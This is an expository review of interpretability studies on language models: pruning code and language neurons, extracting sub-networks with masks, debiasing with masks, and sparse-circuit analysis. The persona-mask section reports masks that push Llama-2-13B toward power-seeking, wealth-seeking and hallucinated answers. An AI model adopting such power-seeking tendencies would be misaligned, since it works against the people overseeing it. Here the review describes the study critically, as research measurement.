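"General text" is a broad category, and a model might handle code much as it handles legal or medical writing. In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) applied selective pruning to Mistral 7B, a general model, for 19 kinds of text. For each kind, they deleted feed-forward neurons until the model's accuracy on it had fallen by about 20%, which took 3.4% of the neurons on average. They then tested the model on all the other kinds.

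Deleting the neurons for code left accuracy at 93% or more of its original level on 16 of the other 18 kinds of text. The exceptions were a second collection of code from GitHub, where it fell to 80%, and StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where many posts mix English with code.

| Accuracy remaining on | After deleting code neurons | After deleting StackExchange neurons |
|---|---|---|
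| Code | 78% | 76% |
| StackExchange | 86% | 77% |
| Wikipedia | 98% | 96% |

Deleting the neurons selected for StackExchange harmed the model's performance on code slightly more than deleting those selected for code, so code also depends on neurons outside the set selected for it. Other subjects showed similar links. For example, deleting the neurons for one collection of medical papers also lowered scores on exam questions about anatomy and genetics.

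After the code neurons were deleted, Mistral's score fell to 80% of its original level on formal logic but rose to 118% on abstract algebra. Each test has only a hundred or so questions, so both changes could easily be due to chance.

Pochinkov and colleagues then measured how many selected neurons each pair of text types shared, both in Mistral and in the same network with random weights. The pattern of overlaps was partly the same in both, so some of the apparent organisation must come from vocabulary alone, as with gender in the untrained encoders. Training reduced most of the overlaps, but those between similar kinds of text, such as different collections of medical papers, stayed the same or grew.

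### Removing one library or method

In models built for code, researchers can look for something much narrower than the whole ability to write code. Haider, Farooq and colleagues (2024), in *Looking into Black Box Code Language Models*, tried to remove knowledge of particular libraries and methods from two models with 2.7 billion parameters. PolyCoder was trained only on code, while CodeGen-Mono was trained on general text, then code in six languages, then Python.

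For each of a model's 327,680 feed-forward neurons, Haider and colleagues collected the 50 pieces of code that activated it most. If the construct they wanted to remove appeared in any of the 50, they set the neuron's input weights to zero. They then measured how often the model predicted the right token, both where the code used the construct and in code without it.

| Model and language | Construct | Accuracy lost on it (points) | Accuracy lost on other code (points) |
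|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, Python | NumPy library | 20.0 | 3.4 |
| CodeGen, Python | PyTorch library | 11.0 | 1.0 |
| PolyCoder, Go | `log` package | 7.1 | 0.9 |
| PolyCoder, Go | `time` package | 31.8 | 7.0 |
| PolyCoder, Java | `.equals(` method | 12.5 | 2.0 |
| PolyCoder, Java | `.get(` method | 24.2 | 10.9 |

Haider and colleagues conclude that knowledge of each construct is localised and can be edited without much harm to the rest. Every deletion harmed the intended construct more than other code, but the damage to other code was not always small. It was greatest for `.get(`, which appears in all kinds of Java programs.

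The experiment had no random control, which matters because the selection rule is loose. A neuron qualifies if just one of its 50 examples contains the construct. The same rule selected 114,020 neurons for NumPy, more than a third of the model's neurons. Haider and colleagues say they switched off only a small percentage of neurons, so it is unclear how large the deleted sets were. They also drew their test lines from the collection they had used to find the neurons, which could make the effect look more specific than it is.

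None of the deletions removed a construct completely. CodeGen still predicted the right token after `np.` 41% of the time, down from 61%. Haider and colleagues suggest that this is partly because they did not delete neurons that respond to several unrelated things.

### Neurons for one programming language and for all of them

Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, looked for neurons specific to one of five programming languages. They compared a general model, Llama-3.1-8B, with a code-specialised one, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Their score combines activity with an estimate of effect:

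score = average of |a| × |∂L/∂a| over code in the language

Here a is the neuron's activation and L is the model's prediction error. A very active neuron scores close to zero if it doesn't affect the predictions. Yin and colleagues counted a neuron as specific to a language if its score for that language was at least 1.5 times its score for any other, then kept only the highest-scoring ones. Their neurons include units in attention layers.

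They set each language's neurons to zero and asked the model to write short programs, which had to pass a set of tests. The table shows the change in the share of problems solved in that language, relative to the intact model.

| Language | Llama: selected neurons | Llama: random neurons | Qwen: selected neurons | Qwen: random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | −86% | −35% | −49% | −8% |
| Java | −44% | +4% | −48% | −6% |
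| Python | −83% | −18% | −43% | −29% |
| Go | −88% | −5% | −94% | −19% |
| JavaScript | −43% | −1% | −19% | −4% |

The clearest case is Go in Llama, where deleting 315 neurons, about one in 4,000, reduced the number of Go problems solved from 57 to 7 out of 164, but the number of Python problems solved only from 76 to 73. Deleting the Python neurons reduced success in Python by 83% and in Go by 23%, so the two languages show a fairly good double dissociation.

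Deleting Llama's Python neurons reduced its success in JavaScript by 78%, but deleting its JavaScript neurons slightly improved its performance in Python. In Qwen, deleting the Python neurons hardly affected JavaScript. How two languages share neurons therefore depends on the model as well as the languages.

Yin and colleagues also tried activation-probability entropy, which selects neurons by activity alone. Deleting the 2,549 C++ neurons it selected in Llama reduced success in C++ by 4%, while deleting the 2,290 neurons chosen by the new score reduced it by 86%. Selecting neurons by their effect had also worked better for social bias. Kargaran and colleagues used the entropy method, so they may have underestimated how specialised neurons are for particular programming languages.

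Deleting 2,290 random neurons from Llama, about 0.2% of the total, reduced success in C++ by 35%, while deleting 1,008 random neurons slightly improved success in Java. Because the effects of random deletions vary so much, it would be safer to compare each selected set with many random sets than with one.

Yin and colleagues also found neurons that scored highly in all five languages. Deleting this group, less than 1% of the neurons in each model, left both models unable to solve any problem in any language. Deleting the same number of random neurons reduced success by 49% to 77%.

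This group looks like a candidate for a general coding part. But Yin and colleagues did not test whether the damaged models could still write English. A model that had lost all its abilities would also solve no problems, so the group may be necessary for everything, not just coding. Measuring accuracy on news articles after deleting the group would help settle this.

### Redundancy in models of code

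Deleting neurons has less effect when others carry the same information. Sharma, Hu and colleagues measured this redundancy in seven small models in *Redundancy and Concept Analysis for Code-trained Language Models* (2023). They trained probes for four tasks, such as spotting faulty code and judging whether two programs do the same thing. Each probe could use 9,984 units from the residual stream, and the researchers then looked for the smallest set of units that worked about as well.

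For most models and tasks, more than 95% of the units could be discarded with little or no loss in performance. CodeBERT, a model trained on English and code, is an extreme case. A probe for recognising equivalent programs scored 0.805 out of 1 using all of CodeBERT's units and 0.799 using only nine.

Sharma and colleagues removed units from the input of the probe, not from the model, so the other 9,975 units may have helped to compute the nine that remained. They had also trained the models further on this task, which may have concentrated the relevant information in a few places. The result therefore does not show that the other units are useless or that the nine are a module for comparing programs.

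The result also holds for RoBERTa, which was trained only on English before the researchers adapted it to the task. It scored 0.835 with nine units. Sharma and colleagues also found several different sets of units that worked equally well for the same task.

### Removing coding while keeping mathematics

Coding is harder to separate from mathematics than from general text, because coding and mathematics both involve numbers, symbols and step-by-step reasoning. In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, Li, Sun and Weng (2025) tried to remove each skill while keeping the other in four models with 2 to 70 billion parameters.

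Selective pruning removed the models' ability to do mathematics while preserving their ability to write code. But using it to remove coding and preserve mathematics made the models produce nonsense, even when only 0.01% of their neurons were deleted (about 46 neurons in Llama-3-8B).

Li and colleagues think the likely cause is that coding and mathematics share neurons. In one small model, they found neurons that respond both to programming keywords and to numbers. But shared neurons would explain poor mathematics better than nonsense. Another possible cause is the deletion of a few critical neurons with very large activations, on which the rest of the network depends. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect this happened when they used selective pruning to make Llama-2-7B less toxic. Deleting slightly too many feed-forward neurons reduced the model's score on exam questions to zero. If the same thing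 happened here, we can infer little from the failure about whether coding and mathematics are separate.

Li and colleagues developed two alternatives to deletion. One, Neuron Adjust, changes a neuron's input value, before the non-linear function, when that value looks more typical of code than of mathematics. Suppose the value averages 4 on code, with a standard deviation of 2, and 1 on mathematics, with a standard deviation of 1. A value of 6 is one standard deviation above the code average, so the method replaces it with the value one standard deviation below the mathematics average, which is 0. It makes this change at random, with a probability that depends on how much more typical the value is of code.

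Key Space Detection, the more effective method, treats the activations in a feed-forward layer as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. It draws a box around the points produced by coding problems. When a new prompt produces a point inside the box, the model stops and returns a message that the query is not valid. For most of the skills tested, this cut performance on the targeted skill by more than 80% and reduced performance on other skills and general knowledge by less than 10%.

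This second method is a filter that blocks the output and leaves intact all the weights the model uses to write code. Its success shows that the network's activity on coding problems is easy to recognise, but this could be true even if the model used exactly the same neurons for coding and mathematics at different strengths.

### Tests on newer models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compares code with a wider range of abilities by selecting neurons for 46 tasks in six models, then deleting them. Deleting the neurons for one language task reduced performance on other language tasks by 20.4%, but on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. The models made grammatical errors but could still largely reason. Deleting the neurons for reasoning about the physical world instead led the models to write well-formed sentences with wrong conclusions.

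These results suggest that some broad abilities are more separate than AlKhamissi and colleagues found when they removed language units from the residual stream. The results are less informative about code because the study groups it with arithmetic and logic as formal reasoning, and a part that served the whole group would not be specific to code.

*Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (2026) uses stricter controls to look for circuits specific to Rust, C# and PHP in CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.3 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers mean-ablated each attention head and feed-forward layer, kept the components whose ablation had the largest effect, and compared the resulting circuit with 30 random sets of the same size. They also corrected for the number of tests, because among hundreds of comparisons some will look significant by chance. They concluded that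 whether a programming language seems to have its own circuit depends on how many components researchers keep and how they test them.

### Losing the skill or losing the symbols

The most common tokens in Python files include `#`, `(`, `import` and `self`, which are rare in news articles. A neuron that only makes such tokens more likely would be far more active on code than on text. Deleting it would lower accuracy on code, even though it has nothing to do with designing an algorithm.

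Checking whether a model's programs pass tests is a better measure than next-token accuracy, but it has the same weakness. Every function in Go begins with the keyword `func`. If deleting 315 neurons had removed only the ability to produce that keyword, the model would have failed every Go problem even though the rest of its coding ability was intact.

Repeated symbols can also make probe results misleading. Sharma and colleagues trained a probe to label tokens by type, such as keyword or number, then repeated the test with a random label for each distinct token. The probe still got 77% right because it could memorise, for example, that an equals sign always had the same label. After they removed the tokens whose type was obvious, its accuracy fell to about 15%.

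Common symbols cannot explain all of the gap between code and text. Pochinkov and Schoots repeated their analysis without the 50 most common tokens, and counted a prediction as correct if the right token was among the model's ten most likely. The gap widened slightly. But less common tokens, such as function names, also differ between code and text.

*CSP-Atlas* (2026) tests more directly whether neurons respond to a keyword's role in a program or just to the word. It studies a small transformer trained on Python with most of its weights set to zero. A neuron active on a `for` loop, for example, might respond to the idea of repetition or just to the word "for", which also occurs in comments. The researchers recorded neuron activity on 63,800 prompts designed to separate the two. For syntactic structures such as loops, up to 62.5% of the most active neurons in the middle and later layers responded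 to the structure but not to the bare keyword. For Python's built-in functions and other built-in objects, nearly all of the response came from the word.

So at least some neurons in a model trained on code respond to more than the symbols in the code. The evidence comes from one unusual model, and it consists of recordings, which don't show what deleting those neurons would do. Pochinkov and Schoots leave open whether selective pruning removes knowledge of programming or only the ability to handle text in the format of code. One test would be to ask a pruned model to explain in plain English how to sort a list. If it still could, the deletions would have removed the ability to handle the notation but left at least some of the knowledge.

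### Modules or degrees of specialisation

The evidence fits a gradient of specialisation better than a separate coding module. With a module, the pruning curve would have a sharp corner, because pruning would do little harm to text until coding ability was gone and little further harm to code after that. In OPT-6.7B, the damage to text began early and grew steadily. Separation also depends on what is being compared. Code separates fairly well from general text, less well from StackExchange posts and poorly from mathematics, at least with selective pruning. Python separates only weakly from code in general. StackExchange neurons also mattered as much for code as the code neurons did, which should not happen if a model has one self-contained part for code.

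The Go neurons in Llama come closest to a module, but they are better described as a small specialised addition to a common system. Deleting this tiny group had a very large effect on Go and little effect on Python or Java, but it also reduced success in C++ by 19%. Llama also can't write Go without the neurons that all the languages share.

Selective pruning could also make a real module look like a gradient, because it ranks neurons by activity, which is a poor guide to their effect. It will delete some neurons that matter for text and miss some that matter for code, and these mistakes would smooth out a sharp bend in the curve. Applying the score from Yin and colleagues to code and general text would show how much of the gradient comes from the ranking.

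Retraining would be another way to check whether pruning removed the ability to code. If a pruned model relearned it from a few examples, much of the ability must have survived. Pochinkov and Schoots did not run this test because of its cost.

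## Extracting a sub-network and running it alone

To test whether a sub-network is sufficient for a behaviour, researchers keep it and switch off the rest of the network, the reverse of a removal experiment. They usually leave a few other parts on, such as the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back. The result also depends on how they chose the sub-network. There are 2ᴺ ways to keep or remove N components, and a search through them may find a combination that produces the behaviour even if the full network doesn't produce it that way.

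### The lottery ticket hypothesis

Papers on extracting sub-networks often cite *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018). *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* proposes that a large network with random initial weights contains a much smaller sub-network that can be trained alone, from the same initial weights, to match the full network's accuracy in no more training steps.

Let w₀ be the initial weights and m a mask of zeros and ones. The full network f(x; w₀) reaches its lowest error on held-out data after j training steps, with test accuracy a. The sub-network f(x; m * w₀) reaches its lowest error after j′ steps, with test accuracy a′. The hypothesis is that some m exists for which j′ ≤ j, a′ ≥ a, and m has far fewer ones than the full network has weights.

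Frankle and Carbin find such a sub-network, which they call a winning ticket, in four steps:

1. Give a network random initial weights.
2. Train it.
3. Remove the weights that are now closest to zero.
4. Reset the remaining weights to their initial values.

They then train the ticket. In a network for recognising handwritten digits, a ticket with 21% of the weights reached its lowest error 38% sooner than the full network. When they kept the same mask but drew new initial weights, training took 2.5 times as long as for the original ticket. The ticket's success therefore depends on its initial weights as well as its connections.

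The hypothesis is about which sub-networks can be trained well. It doesn't cover where a trained network keeps a behaviour, because step 4 discards everything the weights have learned. The ticket must also learn the whole task, not just one behaviour among many. Ye and colleagues cite the hypothesis as motivation for their persona masks and describe personas as several winning tickets in one model. But they extract these sub-networks from a trained model and never retrain them, so the hypothesis gives their claim little support.

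### Learning a mask by gradient descent

To find a sub-network that already performs a task, researchers can freeze the trained weights and train the mask instead. Csordás and colleagues give each weight a number l, which sets the probability σ(l) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˡ) of keeping it. They start every l at about 2.2, a probability of 0.9. At each training step they draw a random mask:

s = σ((l − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ)

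b = 1 if s is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise

Here U₁ and U₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, and τ controls how close s usually is to 0 or 1. The network runs with each weight multiplied by its b. Gradient descent needs to know how a small change in l would affect the error, but b doesn't respond to small changes until it suddenly jumps. The method therefore uses b to run the network and the smooth value s to calculate the adjustments to l. It minimises this quantity:

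error on the target task + α × sum of all l

The second term lowers l for every weight, and the first raises it for weights that the task depends on. At the end, the mask keeps each weight whose probability is above 0.5. A small α leaves irrelevant weights in the mask, while a large one removes useful weights.

Csordás and colleagues used these masks to test whether networks reuse their parts. The recurrent network had learned addition twice, with separate weights for a + b and c + d, although one set could have computed both sums. This happened even when the two pairs of numbers were presented one at a time, which would have made reuse easier. A feed-forward network also learned two versions, but they were less cleanly separated. Removing the weights for the first sum left accuracy at 20% on that sum and 94% on the other.

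Csordás and colleagues also trained networks to add or multiply two numbers, with the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the middle. They conclude that sharing depends more on where information enters and leaves a network than on how similar two operations are. They found a related problem in transformers that translated written commands into actions, where some weights served only particular combinations of commands even though the same rules governed every combination.

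If language models also duplicate functions, a mask learned on prompts like "The nurse said that" may capture only one of several copies of the stereotype. But the networks in these experiments were small. A language model has to fit far more abilities into its weights, so it may have to reuse more functions instead of duplicating them.

### Sub-networks in random networks

The main objection to extraction is that the mask may create the behaviour. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019), Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues searched for masks in untrained image classifiers. They gave each random weight a score, kept the weights with the highest scores in each layer, and adjusted only the scores by gradient descent. A large random network contained a sub-network that classified ImageNet photographs as accurately as ResNet-34, a smaller network with trained weights.

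This is less surprising given the number of possible masks. A network with only 40 weights has about a trillion, so if one in a billion performed a task well, about a thousand would work. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, also found masks that made a transformer with random weights translate between languages. With trained word embeddings added, the best sub-network reached 98% of a small trained transformer's score on one benchmark.

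The random network could not classify photographs or translate before the search. Choosing the mask was a form of training that selected weights instead of adjusting them. So when a sub-network of a trained model performs a task alone, the search may have created the ability. Even if it didn't, the full model may not use those weights in the same way.

One reply is to run the same search on a random network and compare the results. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) did this in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, using three versions of BERT: the trained model, one with its layers reset to random weights, and one with its word embeddings reset too. The table shows the best sub-network's score for each version, out of 100.

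| Task | Trained BERT | Layers reset | Layers and embeddings reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Finding grammatical links between words | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Recognising names | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |

The objection partly holds for parts of speech, where random layers did almost as well as trained ones. A word's part of speech depends largely on the word itself, which the embeddings already represent. For grammatical links, trained layers scored more than 30 points higher than random ones, so the mask cannot have created the whole ability.

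Cao and colleagues also limited how much information a mask could hold by keeping or removing each of BERT's 72 weight tables as a whole, rather than masking single weights. Such a mask contains only 72 zeros and ones, too few to store a grammar, yet accuracy stayed high on parts of speech and grammatical links. However, they trained a new output layer along with each mask, and this layer could have learned part of the task.

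Another reply is to combine extraction with removal. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained networks on tasks with two sub-tasks. In one task, the network was given four pictures of two shapes and had to find the one that broke the rule "one shape is inside the other and touching it". They learned a mask for one sub-task, such as "inside", and tested the sub-network it selected in two ways. Running the sub-network alone should preserve the ability to judge "inside" and lose the ability to judge "touching", while removing it from the full network should do the reverse.

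Even in random networks, the search could find sub-networks that performed one sub-task and not the other. But removing such a sub-network from a random image classifier reduced both sub-tasks to guessing, not just the one it performed. In a small random BERT, removal often left that sub-task working and harmed the other one. The removal test can therefore expose sub-networks that pass the extraction test only because of the search.

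Many of the trained networks passed both tests, including BERT models trained to judge whether a subject and verb agreed. Lepori and colleagues found cleaner separation in BERT models pretrained on general text than in those trained only on the task. The separation was not always complete. One image classifier appeared to handle "touching" in a compact part of the network but to count shapes across a wider area. Three of the reported patterns did not differ significantly from those in random networks.

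A third control applies a random mask to the trained network. In *Examining Modularity in Multilingual LMs via Language-Specialized Subnetworks* (2023), Choenni, Shutova and Garrette removed attention heads from a multilingual model until only those needed for one language remained. They then estimated which training examples had most influenced each answer. Using a language's own sub-network usually increased the share of helpful examples that were in that language, by 1 to 8 percentage points. The researchers tried shuffled masks only on German, where the masks did not produce this increase. The specialisation was modest, and on one task the sub-networks for German and Russian lay entirely within the one for English.

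### A sub-network for predicting the next word from the current one

Some of these controls appear in *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025), in which Chang and Bergen extracted a very simple ability from GPT-2 and Pythia models. A bigram model predicts the next token from the current token alone. After "New", for example, it might give "York" a high probability whatever came earlier in the text. Chang and Bergen froze each model's weights and searched for a mask that minimised:

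difference from the bigram predictions + λ × share of weights kept

They measured success by the correlation between the sub-network's surprisals and those of a real bigram model. Surprisal is −log p, where p is the probability a model gives the actual next token. In every model, they found sub-networks with a correlation above 0.95.

The correlation stopped improving at about 10 million weights, whatever the size of the model, but much smaller sub-networks also did well. In Pythia 1B, one with 1.4 million weights, or 0.17% of those outside the embeddings, reached a correlation of 0.959. The full model's correlation was lower, at 0.632, because it also uses earlier words. Without the size penalty, most masks kept about half of the weights, since nothing in the training penalised keeping irrelevant ones.

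The first feed-forward layer contained the largest share of each sub-network. Masks found in the model before training were concentrated in the same layer, so the location is probably due in part to the transformer's design or the search itself, rather than only to where the model learned bigrams.

Chang and Bergen repeated the search in versions of Pythia 1B with random weights:

| Version of Pythia 1B | Correlation with bigram model |
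|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.987 |
| All weights random | 0.896 |
| Trained embeddings, all other weights random | 0.986 |

With trained embeddings, a mask over random weights reproduced bigrams as well as a mask over trained weights. Extraction alone is therefore no evidence that the trained layers contain a special part for bigrams. However, these masks were not penalised for size, so the comparison doesn't show whether a random network also contains a bigram sub-network as small as 1.4 million weights.

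The removal test provides better evidence that the trained model uses the sub-network. Deleting the sub-network made the model repeat a single common token, while deleting a random set of weights of the same size, drawn in the same proportions from each part of the model, had almost no effect. Chang and Bergen also searched for a small sub-network that copied the full model's predictions as closely as possible. This second sub-network contained 38% of the bigram sub-network's weights, about 15 times as many as expected by chance.

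They conclude that the sub-network is both sufficient and necessary for basic next-token prediction. However, the extracted sub-network was sufficient only for bigram predictions, while the removal test showed that the model needs those weights to predict text in general. The sub-network is a plausible core of the model, but the removal test doesn't show that it is specific to bigrams.

### Masks for gender stereotypes

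Researchers have also used masks to look for gender stereotypes, mainly in BERT. Joniak and Aizawa (2022), in *Gender Biases and Where to Find Them*, adapted movement pruning, a compression method that discards weights as they move towards zero during training. They froze BERT's weights and used gradient descent to learn a score S for each block of attention weights, keeping a block if σ(S) was above a threshold.

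The goal was to find a sub-network with less bias than the full model. The search minimised the squared dot product between BERT's representations of gendered words, such as "woman", and stereotyped ones, such as "nurse". These representations are lists of numbers, and a dot product of zero means that two of them point in unrelated directions. A second term in the objective kept the representations close to the originals.

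The table shows results for one version of this goal. The StereoSet score is the percentage of items on which the model prefers the stereotypical completion, so 50 means no preference. GLUE is a set of general language tests.

| Model | StereoSet score | GLUE score | Heads removed entirely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 62.8 | 79.3 | none |
| Removing blocks of 32 × 32 weights | 51.9 | 62.2 | 0 |
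| Removing blocks of 128 × 128 weights | 50.9 | 65.1 | 6 |
| Removing whole heads | 57.2 | 74.3 | 61 |

When the search could remove small blocks, it rarely removed an entire head. Joniak and Aizawa suggest that bias is spread over many heads rather than concentrated in a few. Lowering the StereoSet score to 57.2 also required removing 61 of BERT's 144 heads.

The sub-networks with the least measured bias were also much worse at language, which makes their bias scores hard to interpret. With 32 × 32 blocks, the sub-network's score for judging whether a sentence is grammatical fell from 58.6 to 0. It also did worse than the original model on two of three other tests of gender association. A model that chose completions at random would get StereoSet's unbiased score of 50, so the sub-network's StereoSet score may have improved largely because it had lost the ability to process the sentences.

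In *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes*, Lutz, Strohmaier and colleagues (2024) further trained two copies of BERT on different versions of the same Wikipedia sentences. One version fitted gender stereotypes, and the other reversed them by swapping words such as "aunt" and "uncle". They then used the lottery ticket procedure to extract a sub-network from each model, removing up to 40% of the weights.

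The masks of the two models differed in fewer than 0.5% of weights. Lutz and colleagues selected the weights that were present in only one sub-network and changed them in the model they wanted to edit:

new weight = old weight + α × (reference weight − old weight)

A weight missing from a sub-network counts as zero. Suppose a weight is 0.4 in the stereotyped model and missing from the reference. With α = 0.5 it becomes 0.2, with α = 1 it becomes 0, and with α = 2 it becomes −0.4.

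The edits moved bias scores in the intended direction. On WEAT, which tests whether a model associates gendered words with subjects such as science and art, setting α to 2 removed the measured bias. Editing the same number of randomly chosen weights had little or no effect. Unlike the sub-networks in the previous study, the edited models did almost as well as the originals on general language tasks. Lutz and colleagues also tried masks over whole attention heads, but these were identical in the two models, so only masks over individual weights showed the relevant differences.

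This is good evidence that a small set of weights can control a stereotype. However, the researchers had deliberately trained the stereotypes into the model, so they located the difference between two rounds of training. BERT's original stereotypes may be spread more widely across its weights. When the researchers applied the method to a model trained on ordinary Wikipedia text, it worked with the stereotyped model as the reference but gave mixed results with the other one.

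Second, some differences between the masks may have nothing to do with gender. Masks from repeated runs on the same kind of data had a Jaccard similarity above 0.98, meaning that more than 98% of the weights kept by either mask were kept by both. Since each mask kept 60% of the weights, two such masks could have differed in up to about 1.2% of all weights, which is more than the difference between the stereotyped and reversed masks. A useful control would be to edit the weights that differ between two runs of the stereotyped model.

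The study also did not test factual gender. In the Llama experiments, removing certain neurons weakened both stereotypes and facts about gender. The same could happen here, especially because the training data changed the contexts in which words like "aunt" appeared.

Lutz and colleagues cite related work from 2023, in which Hauzenberger and colleagues developed separate sub-networks that remove an attribute such as gender on demand. A developer could switch such a sub-network on for screening job applications and off for tasks where gender matters. Its success would show that developers can counteract the bias without knowing where the model stores it.

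### Masks for personas

Ye and colleagues' persona masks are the clearest recent example of using activity to choose a sub-network. Their basic score for a weight is its size multiplied by the average activity of its input. The table applies this score to an imaginary output with four inputs, of which the mask may keep two.

| Input | Size of weight | Activity, introvert | Score | Activity, extrovert | Score |
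|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.60 | 2.1 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.4 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 2.6 | 0.78 | 2.2 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.30 | 3.2 | 0.32 |

The introvert mask keeps inputs 1 and 3, and the extrovert mask keeps inputs 1 and 2. Input 1 matters for both personas, so the masks differ only near the cut-off, where a small change in activity can alter which input ranks higher.

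The contrastive version is meant to make the masks more distinct. One form first divides each weight's score by the total for that output to get the weight's share. It then ranks weights by the difference between their shares for the two personas and assigns each weight to the persona with the larger share. If a weight has 3% of the total on power-seeking text and 1% on power-rejecting text, it goes to the power-seeking mask.

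Ye and colleagues tested the masks on questions with two answers, one that fitted the persona and one that opposed it. The table shows how often Llama-2-13B chose the fitting answer.

| Method | Power-seeking | Wealth-seeking | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | 41.0% | 44.0% | 58.5% |
| Basic activity mask | 51.5% | 54.5% | 89.0% |
| Contrastive mask with the best power-seeking score | 56.5% | 64.5% | 96.0% |
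| Fine-tuning | 64.0% | 71.0% | 97.5% |

The best mask raised the power-seeking score by 15.5 points over a prompt, from 41% to 56.5%, which is about two thirds of the gain from fine-tuning. Guessing between the two answers would score 50%, so a mask could produce the first 9 points just by disrupting the model's preference for the other answer, without containing anything to do with power. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests about 200 questions. The margin of error would then be about 7 points either way, so the remaining 6.5 points could be noise. The hallucination result is much harder to explain by disruption, because 96% is far above chance.

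Ye and colleagues report no results for random masks, which would have measured the effect of disruption directly. The random-network objection is weaker for their method than for learned masks. Their method calculates each score from a small sample of text and does not search for a mask that gives the right answers, so it is less able to create a new behaviour.

Masks that push the model in opposite directions are better evidence, since general damage would not do this. Ye and colleagues gave the model a Myers–Briggs questionnaire, a popular personality test that they acknowledge is not scientifically validated. The model's introversion score minus its extroversion score was −2 before masking, +9 with a mask for one introverted type, and −4 with a mask for one extroverted type. With 60% of the weights removed, the basic method produced the intended type in 43.75% of cases and a refined version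 did so in 75%.

The masks for opposite personality traits were nearly the same, differing on average by 1.34% for introversion and extroversion, 1.08% for feeling and thinking, and about 0.75% for the other two pairs. Each mask is therefore mostly a smaller general language model, with a slight adjustment that favours one trait, so calling the whole mask an introversion sub-network, for example, would be misleading.

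A 1% difference between two masks can still matter. In a model with 13 billion weights, it amounts to more than 100 million weights, far more than the fifty neurons that researchers removed to study gender. Since the masks are otherwise identical, any difference in behaviour between the masked models must come from those weights. The comparison is therefore a fairly clean experiment on the masked models, but it doesn't show that these weights control personality in the full model, where all the weights are present.

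It is also unclear how much of the 1% difference between masks is related to personality. Ye and colleagues calculated each mask from 128 sentences. Two different samples for the same trait might also produce masks that differ by about 1%, because weights near the cut-off can easily move across it. Comparing such masks, and checking whether they give different personalities, would show how much of the difference is noise.

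These percentages do not apply to power-seeking, because the method excludes any weight already chosen for the power-seeking mask when it builds the opposite mask. The two masks therefore cannot overlap, and their lack of overlap is not evidence about the model. Overlap is also a poor guide to how related two personas are. Power-seeking and wealth-seeking are similar traits, but of the weights kept by at least one of their basic masks, only 40% were in both.

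Another experiment suggests that part of a persona comes from what the mask removes. Ye and colleagues applied a mask for an introverted, feeling type to Llama-3-8B, then restored all the weights in one table at a time. Restoring one table in an early feed-forward layer reduced the lead of feeling over thinking from 14 points to 2. The sub-network still had all the weights the mask had kept, so its feeling persona depended on the absence of the restored weights. Deleting the kept weights from the full model would therefore not necessarily remove the trait.

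## Training models so that behaviours sit in separate parts

Researchers can change how a network is trained so that separate parts form, instead of searching for such parts in a finished network. These experiments also provide evidence about ordinary models, because they include models trained in the usual way for comparison. If ordinary training already produced separate parts, the special training would make little difference.

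### Transformers with few connections

Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code that larger OpenAI models had written. The design is close to GPT-2, but after each training step the researchers set all but the largest weights in each table to zero. They usually reduced the number of weights they kept gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

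In an ordinary transformer, every neuron can read from and write to every number, or channel, in the residual stream. The network can therefore spread one concept over many neurons and channels without running short of connections. If each neuron has only a few connections, spreading a concept uses up connections that the model needs elsewhere.

Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple Python tasks, each with two possible next tokens. In one task, the model must close a string with a single or double quotation mark, whichever opened it. In another, it must close a list with `]` or `]]`. In a third, it must follow a variable with `.add` if the variable was defined earlier as a set, or with `+=` if it was defined as a string.

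For each task, the researchers used a learned mask over the model's nodes to search for the smallest circuit that could still perform it. A node is a neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. The search balances task error against the number of nodes kept, and mean-ablates the rest. The target loss was 0.15. Loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of the right token, so this corresponds to a probability of about 86%.

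### A circuit that closes strings

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works in three steps:

1. In the first feed-forward layer, two neurons respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both kinds of mark, so it detects a quotation. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
2. A later attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the last token. A head decides where to look by comparing a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token, and what it copies is called the "value". Here the key comes from the detector and the value from the type neuron. The query is roughly constant, so the head always looks for a quotation mark.
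3. A positive result makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative one a single mark.

The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. Only some of the nodes have the same meaning throughout the training data, so the model may also use parts of this small, readable circuit for other things.

### A circuit that counts brackets

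The circuit for closing lists has seven nodes and four edges. Gao and colleagues simplified it by hand, removing parts that seemed redundant and rescaling others to compensate. First, the model marks each opening bracket. An attention head then averages these marks over all the tokens so far, and the average indicates how deeply the list is nested. A second head compares the average with a threshold, and the model predicts `]]` if the average is above it.

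An average is a poor way to count because it depends on the length of the text. Suppose each opening bracket is marked 1 and every other token 0. In a text of 20 tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket averages 0.05 and a nested list with two averages 0.10, so a threshold of 0.075 separates them. But in a text of 100 tokens, two brackets average 0.02, which is below the threshold, so the model would misclassify the nested list as flat.

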